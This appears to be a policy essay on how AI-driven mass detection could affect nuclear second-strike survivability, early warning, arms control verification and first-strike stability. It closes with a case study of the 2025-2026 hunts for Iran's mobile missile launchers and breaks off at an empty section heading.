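# How AI-enabled mass detection could affect nuclear early warning, arms control verification and pre-emptive targeting

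## How nuclear forces survive an attack, and what mass detection means

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A state that could still fire back after a nuclear attack has a *second-strike capability*, which gives its rivals little reason to attack. The strength of that capability depends on the force's *survivability*, the share of it that would remain usable after an attack. For decades, the weapons that states trusted most to survive were those an enemy could not find. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change that, because it can sort satellite images, radar returns, underwater sound and intercepted radio signals far faster than human analysts. *Mass detection* means using AI on data from many sensors to find and identify many military objects over wide areas. A government could use it to notice an attack in preparation, to check whether a rival keeps to an arms limit,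 or to choose targets for a strike on the rival's nuclear weapons.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that they owned about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Some 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired. Armed forces had deployed about 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of those on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China has about 620 and is building more, France has about 290, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing its numbers. No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, which capped Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed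 strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor, ending the official data that came with it. Donald Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the limits in the meantime (Daryl Kimball, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November, but there are still no negotiations.

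### Hardening, hiding and numbers

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name three ways to protect a nuclear force: hardening it, hiding it, or making it too large for an attacker to destroy completely.

Hardening mostly means silos. A silo is a reinforced shaft that holds one missile, and the American Minuteman silos go down about 24 metres. Nobody hides a silo for long. Digging one takes special equipment and leaves a large heap of earth, as Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, point out, and within two months of 2021 private analysts disclosed hundreds of new ones in northern China. So the protection comes from concrete and from the attacker's poor aim, and the aim has got better. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying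 a hardened silo, according to the Belfer Center brief; by 2017 the figure was about 90 per cent. Fire one warhead at each of 200 silos, and the older figure leaves 182 intact while the newer one leaves 20. (A second warhead for each silo would cut the 20 to 2, provided that the misses are independent of one another, which a shared guidance fault would spoil.)

Mobile nuclear weapons survive an attack by hiding. A mobile launcher, or TEL (transporter erector launcher), is a heavy vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. A nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine, or SSBN, carries and fires missiles from under the sea, and Britain keeps at least one on patrol at all times. Neither has protection comparable to a silo's concrete, so both depend on the attacker not knowing where to aim.

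Having more weapons multiplies the protection that the other two methods give. Suppose a state has *N* weapons, and an attacker knows the position of each with probability *f* when a warhead arrives. If the attacker knows the position, the warhead destroys the weapon with probability *k*. Roughly *N* × (1 − *f* × *k*) weapons then survive on average. For silos, *f* is practically 1, so survival depends on *k*. For launchers out on the road, *k* is high and survival depends mostly on *f*. As an illustration, if a state has 100 launchers and *k* is 0.9, raising *f* from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the number of survivors from 82 to 28.

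Mass detection is a way of raising *f*, but it adds almost nothing against silos, whose positions rivals already know. 28 missiles could still destroy many cities. An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation therefore needs an *f* very close to 1 for the whole force at the same time, which is much harder than finding most of it.

A *counterforce strike* is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command, meant to prevent or limit retaliation. It is a *pre-emptive strike* if the attacker moves first because it believes the opponent is about to attack.

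Besides hardening and hiding its missiles, a state that fears such a strike can plan to launch them before the incoming warheads land. This requires *early warning*, which means detecting and assessing a missile attack before it arrives. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust in the first minutes of flight, and radars on the ground detect the warheads later. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), the United States requires detection by both before it would launch its silo missiles under attack. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other.

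*Launch on warning* means firing in retaliation after detecting an attack but before it lands. It saves the silo missiles but leaves leaders very little time to decide. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed a Russian ballistic missile attack on the silos around Minot, North Dakota. The pressure is worse when missiles carry several warheads each. A single attacking missile can then threaten up to ten silos, as Kristensen and Korda note, and leaders may feel that they must use their missiles or lose them.

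The same kind of surveillance also serves *verification*, which means judging from evidence whether a state is keeping to an arms control agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. This standard does not require detecting every violation. Most of the information comes from *national technical means*, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Since the 1980s, treaties have added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections to confirm it. Inspections under New START had stopped by 2021, years before the treaty expired.

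### From sensor to use

Responding to what a satellite records involves six steps: collect, detect, identify, track, decide and act. AI helps a lot with some of them and hardly at all with others.

Physics and geography limit detection most at the collection stage. Cameras in orbit need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide over land in about 30 per cent of hours on average. Fetter and Sankaran examined hourly weather data from 2021 for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite camera could have had a usable view of all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous optical imagery should not seriously threaten a nuclear deterrent.

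Synthetic aperture radar builds images from the echoes of microwave pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. Canada's RADARSAT-1, launched in 1995, cost some $840 million in 2022 prices, whereas the small radar satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE cost $5 million to $10 million each. Each small satellite covers much less ground per orbit, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could keep a persistent watch on the Earth's surface. Light and radar barely penetrate seawater, however, and the surface waves a submarine makes get weaker the deeper it travels. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, produces nothing that a radar satellite can detect.

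Then there is revisit time, the gap between one look at a place and the next. The 21 SkySat imaging satellites of the American company Planet averaged six looks a day in 2024, with plans for up to 30. Suppose, generously, that the looks come at even intervals, and that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. With six looks a day it has four hours between them and could be anywhere within 160 kilometres of its last position, a circle of about 80,000 square kilometres. With 30 looks the radius shrinks to 32 kilometres and the circle to about 3,200 square kilometres. Five times the looks, in other words, leave a twenty-fifth of the area to search. (Launchers mostly need roads, which cuts both areas a good deal, while night and cloud take back some of the gain.)

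At this step, AI can choose where to point sensors next, which specialists call cueing, but it cannot clear clouds or make a satellite pass over sooner. Morić and Korda describe how cueing could work at an air base. Radar satellites monitor the base in all weather, and an algorithm detects, classifies and counts the bombers in the radar images. Once the sky clears, the system points sharper optical sensors at the aircraft of interest.

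Detecting means noticing that something is there, and identifying means working out what it is. Both depend on the image's resolution. At 2.5 to 4.5 metres, an analyst can make out the vehicles that load a missile into a silo, but making out an open silo door requires 1.2 to 2.5 metres. Some distinctions can be too fine even for the sharpest images in common commercial use. Nuclear-capable American B-52 bombers have a 30-centimetre fin on each side of the fuselage that other B-52s lack. In 30-centimetre imagery that fin is one pixel long, which gives an algorithm very little information.

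When the images are good enough, though, AI is well suited to sorting them. Engineers train a neural network on large numbers of labelled images, adjusting its weights until it classifies them correctly, and then run it on new ones. The network can sort far more images than a team of analysts could, so the analysts can spend their time on the few that deserve a second look.

States can use disguise and decoys to make mobile missiles harder to detect. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle was outwardly identical to a common articulated lorry. Soviet highways had hundreds of thousands of such lorries, and Fetter and Sankaran judge that the missile vehicle would have been indistinguishable from them in the best satellite imagery. Even without disguise, a network that mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher would produce 300 false launchers in a country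 with 300,000 lorries, which could easily exceed the number of real ones. States may also save their best decoys and camouflage for wartime, in which case nobody can be confident beforehand that an algorithm trained on peacetime images would still work in a war.

*Tracking* an object, which means keeping its position known from one observation to the next, is harder than detecting it once, because a single long gap between observations can lose it. AI can help by combining data from different sensors, working out that a radar echo, a burst of radio and a blurred photograph probably all belong to the same vehicle. It can also learn normal patterns of movement, such as which roads a unit uses, how often it goes out and how long it stays away. Radar imagery already allows a modest version of this at air bases, where an algorithm compares successive satellite passes and flags the objects that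 have moved. But forecasts based on a unit's habits become less reliable when those habits change, and a force that expects war has good reason to change them.

People still make the decisions. Kristensen and Korda report that AI is assumed to serve mainly in support functions in nuclear command systems, such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, although secrecy makes this hard to check. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that software outside the nuclear system, such as the image recognition in the Pentagon's Project Maven, can shape what leaders believe in a crisis without their knowing. People under time pressure also tend to trust machines too much.

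Software cannot eliminate the time a weapon takes to reach its target. A long-range ballistic missile needs 20 to 40 minutes, and a cruise missile would need hours to reach nuclear targets deep inside Russia or China. A mobile launcher can drive away in that time. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive a new target position in flight, because it fears an enemy could interfere with the signal. The remaining method is a barrage, which means hitting every place the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for each launcher that must stay on one road, and several dozen if it can switch roads or leave them. A state could therefore know the current location of every enemy launcher and still be unable to destroy them all.

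### One image of a garrison

When Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are not on patrol, their crews typically keep them in fixed structures inside designated basing areas. A satellite image of such a garrison might show open sheds and nine fewer launchers than the day before.

An officer on warning duty may see nine launchers leaving a garrison as the first move of an attack, since a state about to fire would want to protect its other missiles. But the state may just as well fear an attack itself or be holding an exercise, and the officer cannot tell which from the image alone. Software trained on the garrison's past departures would help by showing whether this one is unusual. Nine launchers leaving on a usual training day would mean little, but the same departure from every garrison in the country on the same night would be alarming.

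A treaty monitor would be much less alarmed by the same image. New START assigned each mobile launcher to a declared base but did not require notice when launchers dispersed on operations, so empty sheds did not violate the treaty. The monitor wants to know whether the launchers at all the bases add up to the declared total, and can wait for these nine to return. Morić and Korda suggest marking launchers so that satellites can count them in garrison, and letting the owner cover or remove the markings before a patrol. This would allow monitors to count launchers without making them easier to track on patrol.

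Once the launchers have left, their empty sheds are no longer worth hitting, and an attacker has to search an area that grows as the launchers drive. If the last image showing them in place is two hours old, they are within two hours' drive of the sheds, and other sensors can start searching the roads. A slightly earlier image, showing the launchers still inside and the crews getting ready to leave, might be even more valuable to the attacker. Fetter and Sankaran warn that detecting such preparations could create "perceived windows of opportunity for preemptive attack", even if nobody can track the launchers once they leave.

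Information stays useful for very different lengths of time in verification, early warning and targeting. A treaty count may still be good after a month, a warning is useful for hours, and the position of a launcher on an open road is useful for perhaps a few minutes. A monitoring system that is far too slow for targeting could therefore be adequate for verification, while one fast enough for targeting can do all three jobs. The state being observed cannot tell from the satellite overhead which use its rival intends.

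## Why better detection might make nuclear war more likely, or less

Two governments can both want to avoid nuclear war and still each fear that the other is about to start one. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether such fears could feed on each other until one side attacked. He illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with an armed householder who comes face to face with an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but either might if he thinks the other is about to, or if he thinks the other expects him to.

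Schelling tested the idea with a game between two sides. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking through irrationality or by accident, and both sides know both chances. If the chance is 20 per cent on each side, both do best by waiting. If it is 80 per cent, each does better by attacking whatever the other chooses, although both would be slightly better off if both waited. Below 50 per cent, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the danger, and above it war is certain.

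Fear does not build up gradually between two sides that calculate correctly, but Schelling found that it could once they relied on imperfect warning systems. An operator may mistake an aircraft for a seagull and miss an attack, or mistake a seagull for an aircraft and possibly start a war. Without spending more, a state can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. A frightened state will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to accept more false alarms too. Better sensors could reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

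### Measuring the incentive to strike first

*First-strike stability* is a condition in which neither side, even in a crisis, sees enough advantage in striking first to do so. Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, tried to measure it in the 1980s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Kent thought that leaders in a crisis might compare striking first with waiting, whereas strategists at the time mostly asked whether a nuclear war would be worse for the Soviet Union than peace. The expected harm from waiting is the harm of going second multiplied by the probability that the other side attacks.

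Kent and David Thaler published an index of first-strike stability in 1989, and Kent explains it in a memoir for RAND, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). The cost of a nuclear exchange to each side is

*C* = *D*(own) + 0.3 × (1 − *D*(other))

where *D*(own) is the share of its people, industry and other valued assets that the side loses, and *D*(other) is the share that its opponent loses. The second term counts damage that a side fails to inflict as a cost, though a smaller one than damage it suffers. (Kent chose the 0.3, and the method works with other values.) If each side loses 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. Let *C1* be the cost to a side that strikes first and *C2* the cost to the same side if its opponent does. The index is then

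(*C1*/*C2* for the United States) × (*C1*/*C2* for the Soviet Union)

Kent's index is 1 if neither side gains anything by striking first, and 0 if either could do so without losing anything. Kent used it to compare forces, not to judge whether any of them was safe. It covers only the weapons and how each side bases them. Panic, false information and misread intentions can also make a crisis dangerous, but Kent did not think anyone could quantify them.

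The form of the index is partly a choice. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a note from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, points out that there is no obviously right way to add damage to oneself and damage to an enemy, because they fall on different parties. American analysts mostly used the ratio *C1*/*C2* or the difference between the two costs, which usually give similar results. Some Russian analysts used *C2* alone, which can give very different results.

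In Canavan's model, each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads apiece. The ratio *C1*/*C2* is about 0.25 when a warhead nearly always destroys its target, about 0.6 when it has a 60 per cent chance of doing so, and 1 when the chance is 40 per cent. Finding mobile missiles lowers the ratio just as better aim does, because a warhead aimed at a launcher's old position won't destroy it.

### How sure a leader has to be

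In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, another RAND paper, Ellsberg (1960) worked out how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first looks better than waiting. In a simplified version, *p* is the chance, in a leader's mind, that the opponent will attack, *D1* is the damage the leader's country suffers if it strikes first, and *D2* is the damage if the opponent does. If avoiding nuclear war involves no losses, the expected damage is *p* × *D2* from waiting and *D1* from striking first. Striking first therefore looks better when *p* exceeds *D1*/*D2*.

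Suppose that *D2* is 100 and that *D1* is 80, because most of the enemy's hidden weapons would survive to retaliate. The threshold is 0.8, so the leader would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of an attack. If better detection cuts *D1* to 20, the threshold falls to 0.2. A suspicion that was far too weak to act on is now strong enough, even though the enemy's intentions have not changed. *D2* is still 100, so an analyst who looked only at the damage from going second would notice no difference. Reliable warning and verification affect *p* instead, by giving the leader better evidence about what the enemy is doing.

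Each *C1*/*C2* in Kent and Thaler's index is a threshold of this kind, and the index multiplies the two. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and whichever strikes first destroys everything the other values. The attacker loses 80 per cent of what it values in retaliation, or 20 per cent if it can find the other side's mobile weapons. Kent's cost formula gives the following thresholds for these illustrative numbers.

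| Who can find the other's weapons | A's threshold | B's threshold | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Only A | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

When only A can find the other side's weapons, A's threshold falls sharply, but B's falls only from 0.75 to 0.65. This exposure gives B little new reason to strike first unless *p* changes. But *p* will probably rise, because B knows that A now needs much less provocation to attack. When each side can find the other's weapons, both have low thresholds and know that the other does too. Ellsberg suggested that Schelling's reciprocal fear matters most in this case.

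The model leaves out a good deal. Because *D1* is an average, the model treats a certain loss of 20 the same as a one-in-five chance of losing everything and a four-in-five chance of losing nothing, though few leaders would. It also assumes that a country that avoids nuclear war loses nothing, but a government losing a conventional war may expect to lose a great deal anyway. Ellsberg's full formula includes this loss as *W*, which changes the threshold to (*D1* − *W*)/(*D2* − *W*). With *D1* at 80, *D2* at 100 and *W* at 50, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6 even if detection does not improve.

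Leaders may also act without weighing a first strike against waiting. Ellsberg listed impulsive decisions and unauthorised action by subordinates among the ways deterrence could fail. He still thought the comparison mattered in those cases, because a government takes more care to avoid accidents and hasty decisions when striking first looks much worse than waiting.

### How detection could make war more likely

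One argument is that better detection makes war more likely because retaliation depends on hidden weapons, and AI makes weapons harder to hide. In this view, a state that fears losing its weapons will disperse them, build more, delegate authority to launch them, or plan to fire on warning of an attack, and each of these responses raises the risk of war.

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, accept that retaliation now depends on hiding, because silos no longer offer much protection. The strongest reason to doubt that this makes better detection dangerous is that retaliation does not take many weapons. Kent assumed that 2,000 weapons would destroy about 80 per cent of what the United States valued. A retaliating enemy would aim at the most valuable targets first, so the first few hundred weapons would do a disproportionate share of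 the damage. An attacker who struck first and destroyed half of the 2,000 would therefore prevent well under half of the damage, and *D1* would still be high. This protects large arsenals much better than small ones.

Experts disagree about whether AI is making nuclear forces harder to hide. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops where AI researchers and nuclear specialists considered AI and nuclear risk up to 2040. At one, a group made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that learn to produce realistic fakes, disagreed and thought that states could use such techniques to keep an enemy from tracking their launchers. Other sceptics doubted that there would ever be enough data, or that software could tell launchers from decoys. Lieber and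 Press, who have calculated how well satellites can watch a country's roads, are closer to the first group's view.

Good tracking alone would not be enough to destroy mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn report that a ballistic missile attack with a ten-minute flight would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to cover a single launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough, and conventional weapons might work from a few minutes' flight away. An attacker would therefore have to move forces to the edge of the enemy's territory, where the enemy would probably notice them. Geist and Lohn see an opportunity for arms control, since states could agree to keep such weapons at a distance and check that they did. Without an agreement, the arrival of those forces could convince the enemy that it must use its missiles or lose them.

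Russia offers some evidence that fear leads states to change their forces. It once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn argue that fear for the mobile missiles helped push it back to large silo missiles such as the Sarmat, which it might have to launch during an attack. They also attribute Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, Poseidon, to worries about American targeting and missile defences. Chinese planners have similar fears about their own launchers.

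But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates, which gives them a strong reason not to hand over control of nuclear weapons. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. These commitments make full automation less likely, but they do much less to discourage launch on warning, which a state can adopt with a human in charge at every step.

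The weakest part of the argument is the claim that all of these responses raise the risk of war. Kent found that dispersing forces in a crisis improves first-strike stability, contrary to the popular view that it makes war more likely. The state that disperses would lose less by waiting, and its rival would suffer more if it struck first. Building more weapons does not reduce first-strike stability either, as long as each side keeps a large force that the other cannot target. Both measures have drawbacks that the index does not cover, since an arms race worsens relations and a rival may mistake dispersal for preparation to attack. Kent preferred forces that are always hard to find, so that nobody has to decide to protect them during a crisis.

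Delegating launch authority and planning to fire on warning are more dangerous. Both make retaliation more likely by making it easier to launch, including by mistake. A state that adopts them because it fears detection could, like Schelling's frightened operator, launch in response to something as harmless as a seagull.

### How detection could make war less likely

Better sensing could also make nuclear war less likely by exposing preparations for an attack, dispelling false fears, giving leaders more time to decide, and letting states check that their rivals are keeping to agreed limits.

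An attacker who cannot prepare in secret loses much of the benefit of surprise. Geist and Lohn think this could make threats against a state or its allies less plausible. They describe a virtuous circle in which allies who feel better informed need less protection, the United States needs only a smaller arsenal, and its rivals relax. But the same sensors can show an attacker when a frightened state's launchers are about to leave their garrison. More transparency therefore helps most when the weapons it exposes would survive an attack even if detected.

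Refuting false fears directly changes *p*. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a leader in a crisis puts the chance of an enemy attack at 30 per cent. A monitoring system detects preparations for 90 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where no attack is coming. The leader's estimate should fall to about 5 per cent if the system finds nothing, and rise to about 79 per cent if it reports preparations.

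For a leader with a threshold of 0.8, striking first looks no better than waiting, whether or not the system raises an alarm. A leader with a threshold of 0.2 would already have been tempted to strike at 30 per cent. If there is no alarm, the temptation goes away, but an alarm makes it far stronger, and 7 in 100 such crises would produce a false alarm. The same warning system is therefore much safer for a leader whose rival has well-hidden weapons.

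However, monitoring can dispel fears only about activity that it would have detected. Missiles on high alert could be launched without much visible preparation, so satellite images that show nothing unusual offer little reassurance about them. A rival may also practise deception, and leaders who know this will give less weight to a report that nothing is happening.

Better sensing could give leaders more time, because a government that notices preparations days ahead can consult, send messages and wait for more evidence. More reliable early warning would also help a state that plans to launch under attack, since it must guard against a malfunction as well as against the enemy. But once missiles are in flight, software can save only the minutes that people would have spent on analysis. AI may also leave leaders less time by speeding up conventional warfare. *Artificial Intelligence and the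 Future of Strategic Stability* describes how this could make a government fear losing too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons, and so push it towards launch on warning.

Verification can reassure states that their rivals have no secret advantage, and Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, credits the monitoring under New START with doing this. But a limit that is easy to check may be the wrong limit. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that merely cutting American and Soviet forces would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the type and basing of the weapons mattered more than their number. A treaty that cut the number of missile submarines without raising the share at sea would remove some of the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. A ban on mobile missiles would be easier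 to monitor than a limit on them, but it would also remove some of these weapons.

Kent's team also concluded, but chose not to emphasise, that some kinds of cheating on a treaty could make a first strike less likely. If each side knew that the other had extra weapons but not where they were, neither could target them. Monitors who found those weapons would be enforcing the treaty, but they would also be exposing part of the other side's deterrent.

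Geist and Lohn's hopeful scenario requires rivals to have equal access to intelligence, peaceful intentions and justified confidence in the system. Equal access matters because a state that can see less than its rival will probably conclude that it is vulnerable. States with the worst sensors would therefore be least reassured by other states' progress in detection.

### Whether a state should want to disarm its opponent

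Some strategists think the ability to find and destroy enemy nuclear weapons is desirable. If war comes, a *D1* of 20 instead of 80 could save many millions of lives. The ability may also deter lesser attacks. Ellsberg reports that Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, believed an opponent would avoid serious provocations if it thought they could lead to an effective American first strike.

Alliances provide another reason. The United States promised to defend Western Europe even at the risk of nuclear war, but a threat to start a war that would destroy one's own country is hard to believe. Denis Healey, a British defence minister in the 1960s, remarked that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. Kent accepted that limiting damage conflicts with first-strike stability. Stability means that neither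 side can do much to limit damage to itself, so any success in doing so lowers the index.

The case against acquiring the capability is that it mainly reduces *D1*, the damage a state suffers if it strikes first. Counterforce weapons help far less if the state waits, since the enemy may already have fired many of the missiles they would have destroyed. Suppose a state acquires the capability and frightens its opponent, so that *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Its expected damage from waiting rises from 5 to 15, which is less than the 20 it would suffer by striking first, so it should still wait. It has paid for the capability, tripled its expected losses and gained nothing, unless the capability has prevented something else, such as an attack on an ally.

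Schelling argued that a state can benefit from its rival's safety. He compared the two rivals to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. In the same way, a state might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack.

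Ellsberg, who rejected Kahn's policy, gave the example of unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them, but they would add a lot to an American first strike. The Soviet Union would therefore need less certainty of an American attack before it preferred to strike. Ellsberg recommended submarines, hardened missiles and mobile missiles instead, because they help a state retaliate without adding much to its ability to attack first.

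Whether better detection makes nuclear war more likely depends heavily on the opponent. Chyba makes this point about missile defence, which might help deter North Korea because North Korea has few long-range missiles. But China could see the same interceptors as part of an American first strike, meant to stop the few Chinese missiles that survived the initial attack. Surveillance has the same problem, because it is difficult to build a system that could find North Korean launchers but would plainly be useless against Chinese ones.

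### Acting on a capability that may not exist

A state cannot observe how well its rival's detection software works, so it has to act on an estimate. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They suggest that a system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that works fully, because nobody would know what to expect from it.

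If A knows that its system is poor, though, its real threshold is still about 0.75, and it has no more reason to attack than before. Only B's estimate of *p* has risen, and B's threshold is about the same. A capability that B only imagines is therefore unlikely to make either side attack deliberately, but it could easily make B adopt launch on warning, and then a false alarm could start a war. The worst case is probably that A also overestimates its system, because A would then act on a low threshold and suffer the full retaliation.

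Chyba proposes judging a new military technology by how fast it advances and spreads, what it does to deterrence and defence, and how it affects decisions in a crisis. Mass detection raises concern on the first point because AI is an enabling technology with many uses, not a weapon that inspectors could count, and progress in it is largely invisible to rivals. A state cannot develop missile defences without tests that other states can watch, but it can improve an algorithm in private. Chyba warns that rivals who cannot see progress tend to assume the worst, and may then adopt a posture in which they use nuclear weapons more readily. The effects of detection on deterrence and crisis decisions could go either way. Chyba lists tracking mobile missiles among the capabilities that could help a first strike, but a technology can also give leaders a clearer picture of events.

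*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that uncertainty might also make leaders more careful, because armed forces want systems that work, they test them strictly, and nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train or check an algorithm. People may trust a new system too much at first and too little later, until their trust roughly matches its performance. The danger is greatest in the early period. The RAND workshops similarly concluded that the riskiest time would be just after AI made something new possible.

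This argument is convincing about a state's own systems, but less so about a rival's. A president who doubts that an algorithm has found every enemy launcher has a strong reason not to attack. But the rival can't be sure that the algorithm missed any, so a cautious rival will prepare for the worst. The article itself predicts that states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. If that is right, the states whose weapons are easiest to find will be the most tempted to rely on rushed or poorly tested warning systems.

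## The hunt for Iran's missile launchers in 2025 and 2026

Israel's air force spent 12 days in June 2025 trying to find and destroy Iran's large force of mobile missile launchers. Israeli and US air forces tried again from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran has no nuclear weapons and its missiles carried conventional warheads, so neither campaign was a counterforce strike. But they are the best real test so far of how many mobile launchers a well-equipped attacker can find when it is looking for all of them.

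### The Scud hunt of 1991

The last big hunt for mobile missile launchers, in the Gulf War of 1991, went badly. Iraq fired 88 Scuds, which are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, from about 36 mobile launchers. The American-led coalition flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets of all kinds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, and reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers, nearly three times as many as Iraq probably had. An official survey cited by the US Department of Defense found that most, and possibly all, of the 100 were decoys or other vehicles that looked like launchers. UN inspectors who searched Iraq after the war found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

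*Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous blogger Secretary of Defense Rock, lists the reasons coalition aircraft struggled to destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991. Iraqi crews moved mainly at night and often fired under low cloud. Coalition pilots saw a Scud launch on 42 occasions but kept enough contact with the site to attack it on only 8 of them. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, which left about 78 square miles to search. A test before the war had shown that aircrews had less than an even chance of finding a launcher even when they had its exact coordinates.

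Iraq's rate of fire fell from about five missiles a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterwards. The official survey attributed this to disruption, because the coalition was attacking the roads between storage sites and firing areas and making the crews' work more dangerous. A steep fall in launches is therefore weak evidence that launchers have been destroyed.

### How Israel and the United States found launchers

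Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2026), missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann says the June 2025 air campaign was arguably the first to hit mobile launchers at scale. Hoffmann attributes this to intelligence gathered beforehand on bases and routes, drones overhead, and Iran's decision to keep its missiles in large underground bunkers.

Iran calls these bases "missile cities". Their tunnels lie under so much rock that most bombs cannot reach them, but a launcher has to come out to fire. According to To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities*, almost all of the bases have roads, buildings and entrances visible in satellite photographs, and the American and Israeli armed forces had spent years locating them. The attackers could therefore start by watching the entrances of a few dozen bases instead of searching the whole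 country.

Israel opened its June 2025 attack on Iran by killing commanders and destroying air defences. Its agents had smuggled drones and missiles into Iran months earlier, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) credits covert drones with disabling a significant number of launchers at the start. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025), a missile analyst's account, treats the loss of command as more important. Iran apparently planned to gather the missile force's entire staff in one bunker near Tehran if it came under surprise attack, and Israel bombed the bunker once they were inside. Iran had reportedly planned a salvo of about 1,000 missiles, but it launched no significant attack for 16 hours and then fired about 200 missiles over the first night.

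Israel trapped the launchers at bases near the Iraqi border by bombing the tunnel entrances, and drones watched for any that got out. *Israeli targeting of Iran's ballistic missiles raises questions* (Binnie, 2025) notes that guided bombs hit some of the entrances at an angle, causing damage that Iran might be able to clear. Armed drones stayed over the relevant parts of Iran throughout the war. They found and struck numerous launchers, including some that were about to fire, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute study *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*.

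By 2026 Iran had adapted by moving some launchers out of the tunnels before the war, hiding them in barns, in thickets and under bridges, and training crews to work largely on their own. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* describes how these crews operated. They prepared as much as they could underground, sometimes in as little as an hour, then drove out. From a prepared site they could fire in about ten minutes, but setting up on a roadside or in a field could add another 30. Satellites detected the heat of the launch and passed the position to drones and jets, so the crew had to pack up and hide at once. Lorries bringing new missiles could also reveal a hidden launcher.

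The attackers collapsed some tunnel entrances and seem to have deliberately left others open, so that launchers would emerge where drones were waiting. They also bombed the bulldozers Iran used to dig out, according to *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues for CNN. The Americans mostly sealed the tunnels instead of destroying them because they had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for a possible war with China or North Korea, according to *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer.

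### What AI contributed

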